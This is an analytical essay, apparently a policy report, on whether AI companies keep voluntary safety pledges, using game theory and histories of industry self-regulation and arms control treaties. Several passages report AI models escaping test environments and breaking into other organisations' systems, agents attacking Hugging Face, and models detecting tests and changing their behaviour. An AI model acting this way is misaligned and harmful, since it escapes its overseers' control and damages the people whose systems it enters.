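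In its best-known lapse, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it made in Seoul, but Google said it was meeting its commitments.

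The Seoul text doesn't settle that dispute. It required companies to assess a model before deploying it and to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but it set no deadline for publishing a report on each model. Google may have completed every test before deployment, but people who used the model in its first weeks had no safety report to read.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI broke the pledge. Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve" if the companies publish the changes and their reasons, which both did. Critics can reply that a new approach should still lead to the promised result, and that a company which no longer promises to stop has changed the result. Both readings are reasonable. Because companies kept the freedom to change their approaches, it is hard to prove that one has broken the pledge, and compliance with the pledge also proves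 less.

In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed tests in which models got beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The incidents show that internal controls failed at three companies that scored above average in the audit of the 2023 promises. They don't prove that any company broke a pledge, because the companies had promised to look for and reduce risks rather than to prevent every escape.

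### What the pledges achieved

In September 2023 one company had published a policy for severe risks, and 18 months later twelve had. Some might have done so anyway, but the Seoul deadline gave managers a reason to finish the work and let outsiders see which companies had not. Researchers could then compare the policies and identify the best practice in each, as Stelling did.

Outside testing has also spread. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a government institute access to their models. The Future of Life Institute now ranks OpenAI first for assessing risks, partly because OpenAI works with a variety of external testers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it didn't disclose which companies had done so or what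 they had reported.

The pledges' most lasting effect may be on the law. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that voluntary policies could serve as prototypes for regulation. Zhang and colleagues find that company frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York, and they recommend that China require such frameworks too. California's SB 53 took effect a little over two years after Anthropic published the first such policy. That is quick for legislation, and treaties usually take far longer.

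Laws account for some of the progress on safety frameworks. The number of frameworks stopped growing after the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller versions of theirs, which the Future of Life Institute links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

Most of the practices that spread, such as publishing a policy, joining a forum and letting outsiders test a model, require money and staff time but rarely stop a release. Keeping a promise to hold back a dangerous model could lose a company its position in the market, and companies weakened that promise. The record since 2023 is therefore fairly good evidence that pledges can improve ordinary safety practice, but much weaker evidence that they would hold back a dangerous model.

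### What would settle the question

The next evidence of whether companies keep their pledges will come at the accord's deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. A missed deadline would count heavily against the pledges, because companies this rich can easily hire an auditor and the president's task force is watching. Meeting the deadlines would be weaker evidence in the pledges' favor, because six companies could hire six firms to do quite different work and all be on time.

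A public account of the work would be more informative. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. A useful report would name the auditor, describe the auditor's access and list the problems found. An auditor with access to internal documents could also answer the 30 questions from the 2023 audit again. If most of the zeros for model-weight security turned out to reflect work that companies had done but not disclosed, companies would have kept considerably more of their promises than the published scores suggest.

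Disclosure would still leave two problems. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and finds that voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. He considers a company accountable only if outsiders can see what it does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. A published audit meets only the first requirement. Rost also notes that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so an honest auditor could approve controls that later fail.

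The most convincing evidence would be a company announcing that it had delayed or withheld a valuable model because its auditor or board committee had found a problem. One case would not prove that the other five companies would do the same, but it would show that a pledge could change an expensive decision. If several years passed without one, outsiders would have to ask whether every model had been safe enough or whether no company had been willing to stop.

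Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI could keep their pledges more easily, since each could publish the framework it promised at any time. MiniMax employees contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The report recommends that countries work together to check companies' safety commitments and track them over time, and published frameworks would give those countries something to check.

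## When voluntary pledges hold against competition

A simple example from game theory shows why a company might keep the cheap parts of a pledge but weaken an expensive promise, and what would have to change for it to keep that promise while its rivals continued developing AI.

### Two developers, two games

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model. Each can choose care, which means taking time to test and secure the model, or haste. The table shows what one developer earns, in arbitrary units. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

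| | If the rival is careful | If the rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Care, in either game | 6 | 1 |
| Haste, in the racing game | 8 | 3 |
| Haste, in the accident game | 5 | 3 |

The racing game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the American and Chinese governments may face. A developer earns 2 more by rushing than by taking care, whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 3 each, although they would earn 6 each if both took care. Each would like to free-ride, which means benefiting from the other's restraint without restraining itself.

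Signing a pledge to be careful does not change the developers' payoffs, so each still gains by breaking it. The pledge matters only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 2. With a fine of 3, a hasty developer earns 5 against a careful rival and nothing against a hasty one, so each developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does.

Developers that release models year after year can punish a cheat without a fine, by abandoning care themselves. The cheat gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round, so a purely voluntary agreement can last if there is always at least a 40% chance of another round. But each developer must be able to see what the other did, and the threat fails if the next round might decide the race for good. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that AI may be approaching that point. A company that pauses for a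 month today falls about a month behind, but if a rival's AI did all the research, the same pause could put the company several months behind.

In the accident game, haste also endangers the developer itself. When something goes wrong, customers and courts punish a lone hasty developer because they can compare it with its careful rival, so it earns 5 instead of 8. When both are hasty, neither looks worse than the other, and each still earns 3. Two careful developers now have no reason to change, even without threats, because one that became hasty alone would drop from 6 to 5. Two hasty developers also have no reason to change, since becoming careful alone would reduce a developer's payoff from 3 to 1.

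A pledge can make a difference in the accident game because each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Being careful is the better choice if a developer is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful. A penalty of only 1 for haste would lower that threshold to one-third. Trust is harder with more developers. If one hasty rival is enough to reduce a careful developer's payoff to 1, a developer with five rivals, all deciding independently, must be about 92% sure that each will be careful.

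People who think pledges will be enough assume the accident game. Jensen Huang's remark that "safety is how trust is earned" makes sense only if customers leave careless developers, and Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, argued that the White House accord makes safety "a competitive necessity". People who want a law or a treaty usually assume the racing game. For example, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a 2026 letter saying that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Both sides reason correctly from their assumptions, but they disagree on an empirical question, namely how much of the damage from haste falls on the developer that caused it.

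A foreign competitor makes care harder to sustain. Suppose two American developers face a fine of 3 for haste, a third developer abroad faces none, and a careful developer still earns 1 when one rival hurries. In the racing game, the foreign developer hurries. The Americans stay careful because they would earn nothing after the fine if they hurried. But each would earn 3 if Congress abolished the fine and everyone hurried, so they would have a good reason to lobby against the fine. A pledge without a penalty would collapse. In the accident game, the foreign developer would also prefer care, provided it trusted the Americans to be careful.

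The result also depends on how far behind the foreign developer is. If it could take few customers from the careful American developers, each of them might earn 4 under the fine, more than the 3 from a free-for-all. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones. That leaves room for a delay of weeks or perhaps months. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

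### Pollution and accidents in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried pledges without penalties for long enough to show results, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is among the more closely studied. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 by requiring all its members to adopt Responsible Care. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

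King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's toxic emissions from a government register, weighted the chemicals by how dangerous they were, and compared the total with that expected for a plant of its size and type. Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

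Voluntary schemes can suffer from adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, in which members adopt the scheme's outward form but skip the expensive work. King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced pollution more slowly than nonmembers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test had little power to detect an effect because few companies joined or left during the study. The results give no sign that Responsible Care sped up the reduction of pollution, but they don't firmly show that it slowed it.

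Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would be a member. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for instance, might lead its owner to join without directly changing emissions at the owner's plant in Louisiana. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so this increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

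The exact figure deserves some caution. The researchers' earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants. Most of its tests showed no difference in pollution per employee, and a few showed increases of 7–9%. But no version showed the reduction the programme had promised. The industry's toxic emissions did fall by nearly half during the period King and Lenox studied. Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

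The same programme seems to have worked much better against accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the American industry's losses from accidents at $3–5 billion a year. In results published in 2013, they found that membership cut the number of accidents by roughly two-thirds. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Such accidents were rare, so the estimate rests on far fewer events than the pollution figures do.

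The two games may explain this. Toxic emissions harm the neighbours, so a company that cuts them pays for other people's benefit. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own staff, so other members' advice on preventing one is worth following even if nobody checks. If this explanation is right, a pledge on frontier AI should do more to stop developers from losing their own secrets than to stop their agents from breaking into other people's computers.

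The association later changed its leadership, brought in outside inspectors and set up a process for disciplining members. King's essay for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, reports signs that these reforms helped, though he credits his own research with prompting them. He also found that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears, even though it had not visibly reduced pollution before the reforms.

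### Government programmes and Europe's carmakers

Governments have often asked companies to cut pollution voluntarily. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Industry met the 1995 target a year early. But releases had fallen considerably before the agency sent its invitations, and other rules were already phasing out two of the chemicals.

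Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the programme caused. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that find voluntary programmes quite effective, others that find no effect and some that find harm. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer compared programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan in *Reality Check* (2007) and concluded that participants typically improved by around 5% over what they would have done anyway. That gain may justify a programme that costs little to run, but 5% more care over a catastrophic risk would be a poor substitute for a binding limit.

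European carmakers' 1998 pledge is a closer match for frontier AI because a small group of rich rivals made it to avoid a law. Their association told the European Commission that its members' new cars sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 in 1995. Japanese and Korean makers promised the same for 2009. Progress was good at first, then slowed as customers bought heavier and more powerful cars. The average for all new cars sold in the EU in 2008 was about 154 grams.

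The target applied to the association as a whole, so no single company had broken a pledge. A manufacturer that sold more large cars kept all the profit but shared the blame with its competitors. The Commission announced in 2007 that it would propose a law, and the EU adopted one in 2009. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and set fines of up to €95 per car for each gram over the limit. Average emissions were supposed to fall to 130 grams by 2015, and manufacturers got there two years early. Official emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008 and by nearly 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015.

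Much of that success was limited to laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between official tests and fuel use on real roads grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015. On those figures, emissions on the road fell by roughly a tenth while the official number fell by 30%. Penalties made manufacturers take the target seriously but also gave them a reason to design cars for the test. AI developers could likewise design models to pass a safety test, and models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

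### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists once stopped two kinds of experiment altogether for a few months. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, into bacteria.

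No breach of the voluntary pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments came to light. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that called for stronger containment in riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made such rules a condition of its grants.

The pause was relatively easy to keep. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and they could carry on with other work. Scientists who broke the pause would have had to publish their results to benefit, which would have exposed the breach. The delay lasted only months and applied to rivals too, and hardly any companies were yet in a position to lose money from it.

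By early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing other laboratories to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. They used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one. The breach was technical and harmed nobody, but it happened within two years of Asilomar, even though the rules carried a penalty.

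### Conditions for a lasting promise

American nuclear operators kept up their self-regulation for much longer. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that found the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." It twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Regulation also limited economic competition between the operators, so careful operators had less to fear from hasty rivals.

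| | Number taking part | Could outsiders see a breach? | Threat behind the promise | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before its reforms | 130 to 160 companies | Only in government emissions data | Expulsion, never used | Moderate | No faster fall in pollution |
| European carmakers | About a dozen | Yes, for the group as a whole | A law | High | Missed the target |
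| Nuclear operators | A few dozen | Yes, through inspectors | Closure of the plant | Moderate, with little competition | Lower risk of accidents |
| DNA pause | A few laboratories | Yes, on publication | Loss of grants, possible laws | Low | Kept |

Pledges have lasted longest when few took part, outsiders could see what they did, the threat of law was credible and keeping the pledge required little sacrifice. These four cases don't prove a rule, and one condition can partly make up for the lack of another. The carmakers met most of the conditions and still failed, which suggests that a distant threat of law does not outweigh a high cost today. The threat of stricter rules also works only while companies believe it. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe can more readily use this threat to push companies into voluntary programmes.

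Frontier AI has only a handful of leading American developers, but their conduct is hard to see. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it began training it or which warnings its managers overruled. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this, and OpenAI has since promised to admit them too. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, partly because each has valuable secrets to protect.

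Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. Fines do depend on that power, but evaluators who could publish their findings would still help in the accident game, where companies mainly need reliable information about one another.

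The threat of a federal law has grown since the midterm elections, although Trump can still veto one. Amodei himself wrote in his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The main obstacle is what companies lose by being careful, though they have sometimes accepted the loss. On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that an Astra model was extremely good at hacking. When testers then said they couldn't tell whether that model was safe, OpenAI released it anyway, Rodriguez reports. The company accepted a pause of a few weeks, but not a delay that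 might have lasted until the science of testing improved.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 more. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

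Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. The effect is so much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The delay therefore gives the company six weeks for security work but hardly any extra time for the rest of the world to prepare. The forecasting model relies on many uncertain assumptions, so the estimate is best treated as a rough indication of the effect's size.

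Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. If it does this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects the wait to delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay the same milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Even the longest of these delays is far shorter than the years Lifland thinks are necessary.

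Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training start. It adds that the announcement was not entirely new, because Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, which is a good reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the news broke, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

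The delay shows that a company can slow one part of its work without a law or an agreement with its rivals. In the racing game, a company would do this only if it lost little by the delay or cared about more than profit, and both may be true here. Anthropic lost more by holding back the model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei said in October that the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. Because he said so only months afterwards, rivals could hardly have treated it as a signal to be careful themselves.

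### "Grading each other's homework"

The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reports that Elon Musk told reporters after the White House lunch that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", which he thought much better than each company grading its own. If the companies checked each other's work, each could see whether its rivals were careful. That would reassure them in the accident game and help them punish a cheat in the racing game.

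The accord does not give companies access to their rivals' work. Townhall argues that companies will look for each other's failures anyway because exposing them wins customers. This is plausible for products anyone can buy and test, but much less so for training runs and internal agents. A rival's accusation is also weak evidence, since the accuser benefits even if it is false.

Rivals may also have a reason to keep quiet about one another's problems. The Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and AI companies may expect an accident at one of them to do the same. A joint pledge can make this worse. King and Lenox warn that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike, and that a member can cite it after an accident as proof that it followed accepted practice. In the accident game, that would reduce the punishment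 for a company that rushes while the others take care, and only that punishment makes care stable.

Nuclear operators do grade one another. Engineers from other companies join the institute's inspections, and the industry's insurer considers the resulting ratings when setting premiums, so a bad grade costs money. Musk's description would be accurate only if the six companies had a similar system, in which each gave outside reviewers access and a bad grade had a consequence.

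### Telling the two games apart

If the accident game applies, more business customers should have left OpenAI for its competitors after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 than a better rival model would explain. Contracts in which a customer gave security as its reason for leaving would be especially useful evidence. If customers hardly reacted, courts and regulators would have to impose most of the penalty for haste.

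Rivals' reactions to Anthropic's delay would also help show whether companies are in the racing game or the accident game. In the racing game, rivals would be expected to use those weeks to get ahead, while in the accident game at least some would take more care themselves. Training schedules are secret, so outside evaluators at several companies would have to confirm the dates. Amodei believes that good practices spread. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

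OpenAI's clause is harder to interpret. It lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them. Rodriguez treats the clause as a sign of the race, but in the racing game a company gains by cutting corners before its rival does. Being careful as long as others are is the best policy in the accident game. If OpenAI means what the clause says, reassurance that its competitors are being careful may work better than a fine. But the clause could also be an excuse kept in reserve, and we can't tell from OpenAI's conduct which it is until a competitor releases such a model.

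A company with a comfortable lead can take some care in either game without falling behind. Anthropic's waiting period would be a better test of whether voluntary pledges hold against competition if the company fell behind and still kept to it, and an evaluator confirmed that it had.

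## The record of arms control treaties

David Sacks dismissed the idea of waiting for an international agreement on AI, predicting that one would take years and would probably never happen. A century of arms control provides evidence on both predictions. Its main treaties bound governments that often distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do today, and they limited weapons those governments thought they might need.

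The table lists nine agreements that states signed and one that they never negotiated. The start of talks is the first formal session or draft treaty in the negotiations that led to the agreement.

| Agreement and what it limits | Talks began | Signed | In force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (battleships and aircraft carriers) | Nov 1921 | 6 Feb 1922 | 17 Aug 1923 | Japan gave notice in 1934; lapsed at the end of 1936 |
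| Partial Test Ban (nuclear tests above ground, under water and in space) | May 1955 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | In force; France and China never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | Aug 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | In force; the Soviet Union violated it |
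| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (long-range missiles and defences against them) | Nov 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | Missile limits ran out in 1977; the United States left the other treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km) | Nov 1981 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | Members destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
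| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1980 | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | In force; members finished destroying declared stocks in 2023 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (all nuclear tests) | Jan 1994 | 24 Sept 1996 | Not in force | Nine required states have not ratified |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | May 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | Expired on 5 Feb 2026 |
| Fissile material treaty (uranium and plutonium for bombs) | Never | – | – | Diplomats agreed on a mandate for talks in 1995; a committee met briefly in 1998 |

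### How long treaties take

Sacks is right that a typical treaty takes years. The nine signed agreements took between 12 weeks and almost 13 years to negotiate, with a median of two years and nine months. Eight have taken effect, between two months and just over four years after signature, with a median of about 14 months. If governments opened talks on frontier AI in January 2027 and kept to both medians, they would have a binding treaty at the end of 2030, after nearly four years, which is about the time since ChatGPT's release.

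The two fastest treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty and New START, each took effect about 21 months after talks began. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference by naming ships that each navy should scrap, and American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's telegrams during the talks. New START's negotiators could reuse much of a 1991 treaty, including its inspection methods, but the negotiators of the first treaty on frontier AI would have no such model to copy.

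Governments often changed their conduct before a treaty required it. The US Navy stopped work on battleships it had agreed to scrap two days after the Washington Naval Treaty was signed, 18 months before it took effect. The American and Soviet governments held their last atmospheric nuclear tests in late 1962, before they had a treaty banning them. Getting rid of existing weapons took much longer. The parties to the INF Treaty took about three and a half years after signing to destroy their missiles, New START gave each side until 2018 to reach its limits, and the United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapon 30 years after signing the Chemical Weapons Convention.

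A cap on training compute would bar developers from starting certain projects, so it would resemble a test ban more than a disarmament treaty. Developers could comply as soon as their governments agreed, or even during talks, although their rivals would still want proof.

The medians make treaties look quicker than they are, because a list of signed agreements leaves out the negotiations that failed. Besides the fissile material treaty, the failures include:

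- the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–34;
- the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control;
- talks from 1973 to 1989 on cutting troops in central Europe;
- an attempt from 1995 to 2001 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

Adding these five failures to the nine successes raises the median time to agreement from under three years to about seven. With four more failures, half of the negotiations would never have produced a treaty. Which failures to count depends on judgment, so history can't give a reliable probability that an AI treaty would fail, but the risk is clearly substantial. Failed talks can still lead to a treaty later. After the troop talks collapsed, a new negotiation took only 20 months to produce the 1990 treaty on heavy weapons in Europe.

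### The Partial Test Ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. Radioactive fallout had reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and public alarm was growing. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three governments stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated.

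The United States and the Soviet Union spent more than four years arguing about inspections for a nuclear test ban. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on instruments, so American officials wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 visits a year, but President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider six or even five. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept two or three at most. The two sides' numbers were close, but Khrushchev objected to having inspectors on Soviet soil at all. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

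The negotiators broke the deadlock by leaving out underground tests. Countries could detect the other kinds of test from outside Soviet territory, so the narrower ban removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reports that talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and produced a treaty within ten days. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 that September.

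The Geopolitechs commentary *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that frightening events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, rather than years of abstract debate, led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The dates support only part of that argument. The crisis of October 1962 made both sides more interested in a deal, but talks on a full test ban still failed the following spring. They then agreed to a narrower ban, which the United States had first proposed in 1959. The crisis probably made the leaders more willing to settle, but the earlier negotiations had given them something ready to sign.

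The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did more for public health than for disarmament. Burr and Montford cite a government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, but they routinely tested underground for decades afterward. An AI treaty could also be agreed quickly if it covered only what outsiders can see, such as the public release of a model, but it would then leave out secret training and internal use, where much of the danger may lie.

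### The Biological Weapons Convention

Negotiators also saved time on the Biological Weapons Convention by leaving out inspections, with worse results. Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in March 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that August, and the conference in Geneva finished its work on 28 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that the American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft.

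At the end of that year the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme violated the convention from the day the treaty took effect in 1975. It employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

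Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in May 1990, after a Soviet scientist had defected and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. According to slides from CISSM (2019), Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, delivered the reply to the Soviet foreign ministry. His book describes the reply as "a lie from beginning to end". President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted an American official who called it a "20-year Soviet violation". Foreign inspectors have never had full access to Russia's military laboratories, so it remains unclear whether the violation has ended.

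The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which continued after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, is the strongest historical evidence for the hawks' argument that a treaty restrains only the side that obeys it. But the American government lost little militarily by complying, because it had already judged biological weapons to be of limited use and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that complied with an AI treaty could lose much more if a short lead in AI could decide a conflict.

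Another Soviet violation turned out differently. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited one. American officials protested for years and said they would not conclude new treaties on long-range weapons until Moscow corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and his government agreed to demolish it. Fred Iklé had doubted that democracies would respond firmly once they caught a violator. The United States did respond in this case, but it took six years to get a result.

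### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Negotiators spent almost 13 years on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and much of its text describes how inspections should work. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice, which many diplomats assumed the Soviet Union would refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted the principle in 1987, American officials began to worry about inspectors at their own bases and factories. The final text lets the inspected country protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or restricting which rooms inspectors enter.

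Chemistry has both civilian and military uses; one ingredient of mustard gas, for example, is also used in ballpoint ink. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore visit private factories as well as army depots, which makes the convention the closest of the nine agreements to what a treaty on frontier AI would need. The American trade association behind Responsible Care helped to work out the inspection rules and urged the Senate to approve the treaty. Its members had a commercial interest in approval because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

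Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and promised to destroy them within ten years of the convention's entry into force, or 15 with an extension. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both well past the final deadline. But inspectors confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, a result that no voluntary scheme in this field has matched.

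Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have had more trouble with hidden weapons than with declared ones. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none is known to have done so. Inspectors under a similar AI treaty might count declared data centres reliably and still miss a secret one.

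### The Comprehensive Test Ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never taken effect, but nuclear testing has almost stopped. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it. Nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (CTBTO, 2026). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Countries have tested on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and only North Korea has tested this century.

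The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty accounts for only part of the decline in nuclear testing, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations began. France and China are better evidence of the treaty's effect, because each carried out its last tests in 1996 and then signed. Stopping had also become easier, since the older nuclear powers had decades of test data and could study their weapons with computers.

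The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force, but much of its verification system is working. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year. More than 90% of its 337 planned monitoring facilities are running, and they detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Governments could likewise set up an AI inspectorate and let it develop and test its methods long before the last required state ratified a treaty.

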